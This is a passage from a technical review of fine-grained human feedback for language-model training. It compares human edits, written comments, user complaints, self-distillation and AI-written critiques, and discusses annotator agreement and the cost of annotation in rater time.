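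The experiment also didn't include a model trained on the highlights as labels, for instance by turning them into sentence-level rewards. Its results therefore favour corrections over ordinary choices but don't show how corrections compare with other uses of the same highlights. The human evaluation had only about a dozen comparisons for each pair of models, and all the results depended on one model with eight billion parameters.

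CH-Wang and colleagues raise a deeper problem with the labels. The procedure marks every step of a revision as an improvement, but a half-finished revision may be worse than the original if its style or argument no longer fits together. They also found that training on stepwise edits could collapse with ordinary DPO. They tried four losses for each kind of pair and kept the one that did best on separate validation data. For every kind except the ordinary pairs, the best loss was a variant of DPO designed for very similar texts.

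### When people make the edits

Meta collected human corrections for Llama 3 on a much larger scale. After choosing the better of two responses, raters could improve it by editing it or by telling the model what to change. Some prompts then had three ranked responses, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. Meta trained its reward model on these rankings.

In the rice example, a rater following this procedure would improve A, perhaps by adding the tip about water, but nobody would correct the storage time in B. The edit would teach the reward model that a safe answer can also be friendly, but the training data would still lack a pair of answers that differ only in the dangerous error.

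For conversations in which Llama 3 used tools such as a search engine, Meta asked raters to compare individual messages. If both candidates had major problems, the rater edited one of them, and the conversation continued from the edited version. This kept an early mistake from affecting the rest of the conversation. Meta found the edits worth collecting, but its account doesn't compare results with and without them, so it doesn't show how much they helped.

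Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that a user's edit can train a model in three ways. The original and edited texts form a preference pair, the edited text is an example to imitate, and training can aim to reduce the amount of editing, since a user who has to change a lot was badly served. They prove that the relative strengths of these uses depend on the user, the data and the model. On two test tasks, a method that combined all three did better than any one alone.

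### Written comments as instructions for a rewrite

Researchers were turning comments into corrections before DPO existed. In the experiment with 100 human comments on summaries, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* had GPT-3 rewrite each summary using the comment, then trained it on the best rewrites. Judges preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones 51 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for a model trained on the original summaries. In a direct comparison, the model trained on rewrites won 57 per cent of the time, with a stated uncertainty of five points.

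A follow-up, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), found that the model's rewrites worked better as training material than human-written summaries, even though the latter were of higher quality. Its suggested explanation is that a model more easily learns to reproduce text close to what it already writes. This is a reason to ask people only for comments and let the model make the corrections. The best results came from combining comments with ordinary binary feedback. On a simple test of removing particular words, only models with 175 billion parameters followed the comments accurately.

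NVIDIA later collected comments and edits from more than 7,000 people. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, describe 81,642 responses with written comments of two to ten sentences each, and 14,461 responses that a separate group of annotators edited in line with such comments. The team did not send responses for editing if most annotators had called them perfect or not helpful at all. Corrections therefore suit middling responses best, since perfect ones leave nothing to improve and unhelpful ones need a completely new answer.

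Wang and colleagues trained one model to write comments and another to edit responses. At first, the editing model returned about 30 per cent of responses unchanged. Human editors keep most of the original text, so a model that imitates them can get most of the words right by copying. The problem disappeared after reinforcement learning with a reward model trained to prefer good edits to both bad edits and unchanged copies. The team had thousands of human corrections but still needed binary comparisons to teach the model which changes mattered.

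They also trained a second editor on the same edits without the comments, which is a version of the control that CH-Wang and colleagues lacked. The table shows how each editor changed the responses of a 70-billion-parameter chat model. The requests in AlpacaEval are mostly much simpler than those in Arena Hard.

| System | AlpacaEval | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Original responses | 57.6 | 85.0 |
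| Editor that reads comments | 64.4 | 86.4 |
| Editor without comments | 67.4 | 84.5 |

Comments seemed to help on difficult requests and hurt on simple ones, though both differences are small relative to the uncertainty. The control is also incomplete, because people made every edit in the training data after reading comments, so the second editor still learned indirectly from detailed feedback. It may have scored well on simple requests because the corrected text already contained what the comments would have added.

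These scores come from editing a response before the user sees it. To train a model that needs no editor, Wang and colleagues generated several responses to each prompt, edited them, selected the best with a reward model and trained chat models to imitate the selected responses. The chat model that wrote the original responses improved from 85.0 to 88.4 on Arena Hard and from 57.6 to 61.3 on AlpacaEval.

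Selection probably explains part of that gain. Choosing the best of 16 unedited responses scored 88.5 on Arena Hard, while the full system with edits scored 91.0 and generated about the same amount of text. In a small human test of the full system, annotators rated 16 responses better than the original model's, 7 worse and 21 about the same. If edits made no difference, a split between better and worse at least this uneven would occur about 9 per cent of the time.

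### Complaints from ordinary users

Chatbot users give written feedback in the course of ordinary conversation. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) classed 26.5 per cent of user messages in a dataset of a million ChatGPT conversations as repeat attempts at a request that included some feedback on the last reply. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct use such feedback to rewrite the unsatisfactory replies, then trained it with DPO to prefer the rewrites. They discarded any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original, which partly addresses the worry that a revision may not be an improvement. They also compared these rewrites with ones made without the earlier reply or the user's feedback, and they report that the user's guidance helped.

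The same project turned labels into corrections. It took 10,000 wrong solutions from the maths data of Lightman and colleagues, in which people had marked the faulty steps. A simulated user then told the model something like "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error", without giving the right answer. Training on the resulting rewrites raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 26.5 to 31.8 per cent. Some of this gain may come just from the model trying again, since every original solution was wrong.

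*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) gives a reason to be cautious about using feedback as a correction. A stronger model answered requests that had drawn negative feedback, once from scratch and once using the feedback. A reward model preferred the version that used the feedback in 44 per cent of cases when it was also given the feedback, and in only 9 per cent when it wasn't. A complaint often adds a requirement missing from the original request, such as a shorter answer. Following it can please that user but make the reply worse for everyone else who asks the original question. If the rewriting model is strong enough, answering from scratch may also improve the reply more than using the feedback does.

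Users also have reactions they never type. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ThoughtTrace*, asked 1,058 people to note privately why they sent each message and what they thought of each reply. Leading models had difficulty inferring these notes from the conversation, which suggests that a model asked to criticise itself would miss some of them. Training on rewrites guided by the notes reportedly raised the win rate by 25.6 per cent.

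### Learning from the correction or predicting the critique

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two uses of detail directly. A small Llama model attempted a task, read a critique written by a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, and tried again. The aim was to improve the first attempt, because users rarely supply a critique before they get an answer.

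Their correction method trains the policy to give the revised answer in response to the original prompt. Each revised answer *y*<sub>1</sub> receives the weight

$$A = R(x, y_1) - \text{average reward of the first attempts}$$

If a quarter of first attempts succeed, a correct revision gets +0.75 and an incorrect one gets −0.25. If revisions were scored against their own average instead, they would all get zero whenever the critique was good enough to make every revision succeed, and the policy would learn nothing from them.

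The other method adds an auxiliary loss that trains the policy to predict the critique. This resembles the failed attempt in WebGPT, except that the target is a full written critique and the policy itself learns to predict it. The table compares both methods with ordinary reinforcement learning on the reward alone. The first three rows show accuracy, and the last two show scores out of 10 from an AI judge.

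| Task | Reward only | Learning from the revised answer | Predicting the critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (Knights and Knaves) | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest-path puzzles | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Competition maths (MATH500, trained on DeepMath) | 55.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| Stories (LitBench) | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| General writing (WritingBench) | 5.92 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

Corrections did better in creative writing, but predicting the critique did better on these puzzles and in maths, so an auxiliary loss can evidently be a useful way to use detail. Song and colleagues argue that it helps most when success is rare. The untrained model solved 3.4 per cent of the shortest-path puzzles, so it needed about 29 attempts for each success that the reward could reinforce. A critique of every failure gives the network something to learn from between successes.

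Another test replaced the critique with a single sentence on whether the first answer was correct. The correction method then did worse on both tasks tested, so the gain didn't come only from having a second attempt. But the critic was about 30 times the size of the learner, and critiques can pass on knowledge that the learner lacks. A hurried rater's comment might contain much less.

### A model that has seen the feedback teaches one that has not

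A correction doesn't require a rewrite at all. In self-distillation, the same language model plays student and teacher. The student answers a question, and the teacher reads the question together with the feedback and works out how likely it would now be to write each word of the student's answer. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use the change as the credit for each token:

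$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here *f* is the feedback. Suppose the policy gave "two" in "up to two weeks" a probability of 20 per cent, but gives it 1 per cent after reading the comment "two weeks could make someone ill". The credit for "two" is then log 0.05, or about −3. The words in the water tip get zero credit if the comment leaves their probabilities unchanged. The teacher's probabilities also cover words the student didn't write, so training can make "three" more likely where "two" was wrong. Nobody has to highlight the passage or generate a new answer.

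Hübotter and colleagues tested this on programming problems, using machine-generated error messages and failed tests as feedback. Their method solved 48.8 per cent of the problems in LiveCodeBench v6, compared with 41.2 per cent for an improved version of GRPO, which received only the reward. Their method also matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. Training the student to imitate correct answers written by the teacher reached only 42.7 per cent, so complete rewrites were not the best use of the feedback here.

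To separate the content of the feedback from its location, the researchers averaged the credit over all the tokens in an answer. Even this version did better than GRPO. Giving each token its own credit improved the result further, and comparing many possible tokens at each position improved it most.

The kind of feedback mattered too. After 60 training steps, accuracy was 39.9 per cent when the teacher was given only the program's output, 42.6 per cent when it was given only a correct solution from another attempt, and 48.3 per cent when it was given both. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) reports a similar effect for agents that act over many turns. A teacher given only the immediate result of an action did 4.5 points worse than one also given the final outcome and a written diagnosis of the turn. A teacher given only the diagnosis did just one point worse.

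All this depends on whether the model can understand the feedback. Self-distillation had only a small advantage over GRPO with the smallest Qwen3 models, and it did worse than GRPO with an older 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. This agrees with the earlier finding that only the largest GPT-3 models could follow written comments accurately.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, applied the method to feedback from people. They used 14,000 real conversations, selected because users had expressed dissatisfaction or asked for changes, and treated each user's next message as feedback on the previous reply. In one example, a user asks for a plain yes or no and complains when the assistant adds an explanation. The extra words become less probable when the model is given the complaint, so training discourages them. If the user's next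 message changes the subject, the probabilities hardly move, so the model learns little from it.

Qwen3-8B made modest but consistent gains, rising from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval, from 83.9 to 85.0 on a test of following precise instructions, and from 13.7 to 16.2 on creative writing. Qwen3-4B improved much more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on hard maths and coding prompts. When trained on the same number of randomly chosen conversations, Qwen3-8B gained only 1.4 points on AlpacaEval and lost 0.6 on the hard prompts. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the replies in these conversations, so the Qwen models were learning from complaints about other models' mistakes.

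Kleine Buening and colleagues compared the trained models with the untrained ones and with a model that imitated the logged replies, which did far worse on most tests. Neither comparison shows that the wording of the complaints was necessary. To test that, someone would have to reduce each message to "satisfied" or "dissatisfied" and train the same model on those labels.

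## Whether detailed annotations are reliable and worth their cost

Rewards, rewrites and self-distillation can only be as good as the feedback they are based on. If a second careful rater would have given quite different feedback, the policy may be learning one person's quirks. Even reliable feedback is a poor use of raters' time if they could have made more useful comparisons instead.

### Agreement on choices and on details

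CH-Wang and colleagues had all four of their annotators work on the same 100 items. For the choice between two answers, they report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

*P<sub>o</sub>* is how often two raters agree, and *P<sub>e</sub>* is how often they would agree if they assigned labels at random in the same proportions. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. If each answer wins about half the time, *P<sub>e</sub>* is about 0.5, and a kappa of 0.47 means that two raters chose the same answer about 74 per cent of the time. WebGPT's raters agreed about as often.

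Agreement on the exact highlights and the reasons for them was negligible. This is partly because the average highlight was about 80 words long, so two people with the same complaint could easily start and stop at different words, and partly because they had 39 reasons to choose from.

Wu and colleagues had two workers each mark the same 300 answers, and also found low agreement on where highlights should begin and end. The workers agreed much more often on whether a given segment contained an error, so Wu and colleagues recorded errors by sentence or sub-sentence. They report only raw percentages, which can mislead because some agreement happens by chance. If one sentence in ten is false, two workers who apply labels at random at that rate will agree 82 per cent of the time. The error rates in the training data allow a rough correction for this.

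| Question | Raw agreement | Agreement by chance | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this sub-sentence irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent? | 83% | 50% | 0.66 |
| Does this sentence contain a factual error? | 92% | 57 to 70% | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Does the answer leave out information? | 85% | 63% | 0.6 |

The range in the second row allows for sentences the team left out of its count. Wu and colleagues say workers agreed more on each of these questions than on overall comparisons, but give no figure for the comparisons. All three kappas are above the 0.47 for choices in the other study, but the tasks differed a lot. Wu and colleagues' workers, the best 15 of about 70 applicants, checked short answers against supplied passages with a human-written answer in view.

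Grades of preference strength look very reliable in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, where Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. But they had first removed the grades and pairs with the most disagreement, as in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, which would make almost any set of grades look more consistent. The grades also varied by supplier. Annotators from one company mostly answered "better", while those from another, who handled the multilingual prompts, mostly gave grades near a tie. The team suspects differences in training or easier prompts. If training is the cause, a developer who gives "better" the same weight everywhere is treating two different scales as one.

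People seem to agree more about corrections than about ordinary choices. Stiennon and colleagues had people improve summaries with minimal edits, and a separate group preferred the edited version 84.1 per cent of the time. On ordinary comparisons, the researchers agreed with one another only 73 per cent of the time. Their larger reward model, trained only on overall choices, scored the edited version higher in 82.8 per cent of cases, so it had already learned most of what training on the edits could add. It did worse when the edits made a summary shorter. People still preferred the edited version in 76.4 per cent of these cases, but the model scored it higher in only 62.6 per cent. Training on choices alone may not correct this kind of length bias.

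### Noise or different valid objections

Low agreement on highlights could mean that the marks are arbitrary or that each annotator noticed different real faults. CH-Wang and colleagues favour the second explanation. They never asked annotators to mark every fault, so a missing highlight doesn't imply approval. They treat the variation as information about the range of people's preferences.

Suppose an answer has 15 faults that any annotator would acknowledge if asked, and each annotator notices five of them at random. Two annotators will then share 5 × 5/15, or about 1.7 faults on average. About two-thirds of each annotator's marks will have no match, even though all the marks are valid. A developer can't tell this from carelessness using an agreement score alone, but could do so by showing one annotator's marks to another and asking whether they are fair. CH-Wang and colleagues expect that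 annotators would often endorse each other's marks, but they don't report testing this.

In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues had crowdworkers and language models mark errors in short texts such as weather reports and phone descriptions, then judged a sample of the marks. Of 108 marks by crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying test, 45 per cent were correct, 16 per cent had the wrong category and 29 per cent were wrong altogether. The models' marks were correct about as often, but their correct marks overlapped with human marks by only 24 per cent, or 51 per cent ignoring the category.

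Both explanations are partly right, because the crowdworkers missed many real faults and more than a quarter of what they marked was not a fault.

Whether overlooked faults or invalid marks do more harm depends on how a developer uses the marks. Sentence-level rewards like those of Wu and colleagues treat an unmarked sentence as correct, so every fault that a rater overlooks becomes a false label. Rewriting uses only the marked passages, so an overlooked fault does little harm, but an invalid mark can lead the model to change something that was right. A developer who wants rewards should have raters check every sentence, while one who wants rewrites may do better to ask only for complaints that raters feel sure about.

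### What the detail costs in time

In CH-Wang and colleagues' study, the full procedure took 9 per cent longer than a simple choice (455 seconds per pair, compared with 419). Either way, the annotator first had to read a difficult question, a source document and two long answers, so asking for detail in the same sitting doesn't add to the reading.

Let *R* be the reading time, *c* the time to choose, and *q* the time for each of *k* extra questions. The total is

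$$T_{\text{together}} = R + c + kq, \qquad T_{\text{separate}} = (k+1)R + c + kq$$

The second formula applies when a different person answers each question, so each person has to read everything. If reading takes five minutes, choosing takes one minute and each of four additional questions takes ten seconds, the questions raise the total time from 6 minutes to 6 minutes 40 seconds when one person does all the work. When five people share it, the total rises to almost 27 minutes.

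Even so, the 9 per cent figure is surprisingly low. Annotators made about ten highlights and ticked about 40 reasons per pair, which leaves less than a second of extra time per tick. They can hardly have done all this on top of a complete comparison. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that people already reason through such points when they choose between difficult answers, so the form mainly records thinking they would have done anyway. For short answers with an obvious winner, the same form could easily double or triple the time.

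Wu and colleagues also conclude that detailed feedback costs no more than comparisons, because both tasks took about six minutes per question. But workers giving detailed feedback marked and corrected only one answer in that time, while those making comparisons judged four answers in all six possible pairs, so detailed feedback took about four times as long per answer.

Collins and colleagues timed questions that people answered separately. An overall comparison of two images took 52.7 seconds on average. Comparisons on a single attribute took from 12.8 seconds for "funny" to 56.1 for "distorted", and the eight attributes added up to 186 seconds. Asking for all eight as well as the overall choice would therefore take about 4.5 times as long as asking for the choice alone. The study's assumption that every question takes equal effort would imply nine times as long.

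### The same hours spent on more choices

A developer with 100 hours of rater time could buy any of the following, at the speeds measured in the three studies.

| Speeds from | Choices only | With detail |
|---|---|---|
| CH-Wang and colleagues | 859 pairs of long answers | 791 pairs, with about 8,200 highlights |
| Wu and colleagues | 6,000 pairs, from 4,000 answers | 1,000 answers, marked and corrected |
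| Collins and colleagues | 6,800 pairs of images | 1,500 pairs, each also compared on eight attributes |

In the first row, the highlights cost 68 choices. In the third, the attributes cost more than three-quarters of them.

To compare the two purchases, one needs to know what extra choices are worth. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised their reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. If detail multiplies the time per comparison by *m*, the developer could have collected *m* times as many plain choices instead, so the detail has to add at least

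$$1.1 \times \log_2 m \ \text{ points}$$

The last column of the table uses the steeper rate of 1.8 points per doubling from the WebGPT project.

| Time relative to a plain choice | Gain needed at 1.1 points per doubling | Gain needed at 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09 times (highlights in the same sitting) | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| 4.5 times (eight attributes at measured speeds) | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| 13 times (twelve attributes, each as slow as the overall question) | 4.1 | 6.7 |

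Detail that takes little effort to record needs to improve the model only slightly to be worth collecting. Recording "slightly" or "much" takes a rater only a moment, and Meta's margin loss added at most half a point, equivalent to about 37 per cent more comparisons at the lower rate. A gain of four points would be larger than most improvements researchers have reported from human detail.

It is also almost impossible to test whether highlights meet this low threshold. If two reward models disagree on 10 per cent of held-out comparisons, as assumed earlier for WebGPT, a team would need about 400,000 held-out comparisons for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain of 0.14 points. A team could therefore discard highlights that were worth their cost and be unable to tell from its accuracy figures.

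These thresholds are rough. Stiennon and colleagues measured the gain per doubling on short summaries, using between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. That range covers three doublings, slightly fewer than the 3.7 in a 13-fold increase. A project with only a few hundred pairs may gain far more from each doubling. A very large one may gain less, since the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model trained on all the data was already approaching the accuracy of a single person. Accuracy on pairs can also miss real benefits, as it did with Meta's safety labels.

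Counting training examples is a less useful way to compare annotation effort. CH-Wang and colleagues calculate that their procedure produces preference pairs more than nine times as fast, because each highlighted fault yields another pair. But they themselves caution against relying on such counts, and the extra pairs made little difference to their policy.

### When an AI system supplies the detail

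AI systems have removed most of the cost of detailed annotation. Kasner and colleagues paid crowdworkers about $500 to mark errors in 1,000 texts, while OpenAI's o3-mini did the same job for $3.60. If people had already judged the texts for about what the crowdworkers were paid, adding AI marks would increase the total cost by less than 1 per cent. The main question is then whether the AI marks match what people object to.

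Language models are fairly good at applying a criterion that a person has written. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) reports that replacing one human grader of student answers with a model did not lower the group's agreement on 91 of 103 criteria. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), AI judges decided whether long research reports met particular criteria. Their agreement with human verdicts was 0.72 to 0.76, where 1 is perfect, at least 12 points below the best agreement between people. Letting the judges also give partial credit made their labels less reliable, lowering agreement to between 0.53 and 0.57.

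A model's consistency with itself is much weaker evidence of reliability, because a model that always made the same mistake would be perfectly consistent. In *Rubricon* (2026), the model that checks responses against criteria gave matching verdicts on 97.2 per cent of them over eight runs.

Three studies compare AI and human judgements both overall and on separate aspects. *iRULER* (2026) used two experienced writing tutors as the human standard for essays. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) had eight people with tutoring experience rate replies to maths students. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) had three experts judge each of 100 pairs of research plans. The studies use different measures, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

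| Study | Overall judgement | Separate aspects |
|---|---|---|
| *iRULER* (weighted kappa) | 0.88 | 0.53 to 0.73 |
| *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (rank correlation) | 0.71 | 0.53 to 0.79 |
| *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (raw agreement) | 69% | 78 to 84% on meeting requirements, 50 to 66% on clear execution |

AI scores for separate aspects are often less trustworthy than AI scores for the whole, partly because errors on different aspects cancel out in a total. This is a problem for developers who want to use AI for detailed scores. In *iRULER*, vague criteria can't be the main reason the aspect scores were less trustworthy, because the two tutors' agreement with each other was at least 0.80 on every criterion.

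Deciding which criteria matter is harder than applying them. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that when models wrote criteria for judging medical answers, they captured some of the general intent of human-written criteria but missed much of the specific clinical content.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured the same gap for preference data. They took 1,000 comparisons from NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data and had GPT-5 split the raters' comments into lists of specific faults, about four for each pair. Nineteen language models then judged the same pairs, each listing its five most important reasons for each judgment. Another model counted how many of the raters' faults appeared in each list, matching each AI reason to at most one fault.

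Even the best models recovered only about 40 per cent of the human reasons. Two models could also choose equally well for very different reasons. In one example, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. Raters rejected a response that exceeded the limit and never named the product. OpenAI's o3 identified both faults. The smaller o3-mini also picked the right response, but the reasons it gave were the emoji and a heading that mentioned the limit. Training a reward model on o3-mini's critique would teach it the wrong reasons for a correct label.

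The 40 per cent figure needs a human baseline, which Wang and colleagues do not give. The lists combine comments from several raters, and another person limited to five reasons might not recover many of them either. The lists also leave out praise, so a model gets no credit for noticing a strength. Models newer than GPT-5 and o3 may do better.

The training experiment in the same study is stronger evidence that human reasons contain something useful. The team trained two versions of a reward model that reasons before it answers. One earned a reward for choosing the response that raters preferred. The other earned

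$$R = R_{\text{reasons}} \times R_{\text{choice}}$$

where *R*<sub>choice</sub> is 1 for the right choice and 0 otherwise, and *R*<sub>reasons</sub> is higher when the model lists more of the raters' reasons and puts them near the top. This is the comparison that *RLBFF* lacked, since both versions reason and only one learns from the raters' comments.

| Measure | Choice only | Choice and human reasons |
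|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 84.9 | 87.1 |
| JudgeBench | 75.7 | 82.0 |
| Human reasons recovered (25.1% before training) | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Resulting policy, creative writing | 62.0 | 69.1 |
| Resulting policy, hard prompts | 19.1 | 21.2 |

The gain in creative writing is well outside the published error ranges, but the gain on hard prompts is not. Training on choices alone also made the reward model's explanations worse. The share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18 to 62 per cent. If a developer uses such a model to generate cheap critiques, preference training may therefore leave those critiques with less of the detail that human feedback provides.

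Rewarding a model for matching the raters' comments should not have helped this much if the comments had been mostly noise. But the gain may come from training the model to cite specific evidence, and reasons written by a strong AI system might teach that just as well. Wang and colleagues did not report a version trained on AI-written reasons, so the experiment doesn't show that the reasons have to come from people.

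Kasner and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a model marks faults in the text first and a person corrects the marks. Reviewers should be able to accept or reject a mark more quickly than they could find a fault, and their decisions would show directly whether people endorse objections they did not raise. However, reviewers might stop looking for faults the model missed.
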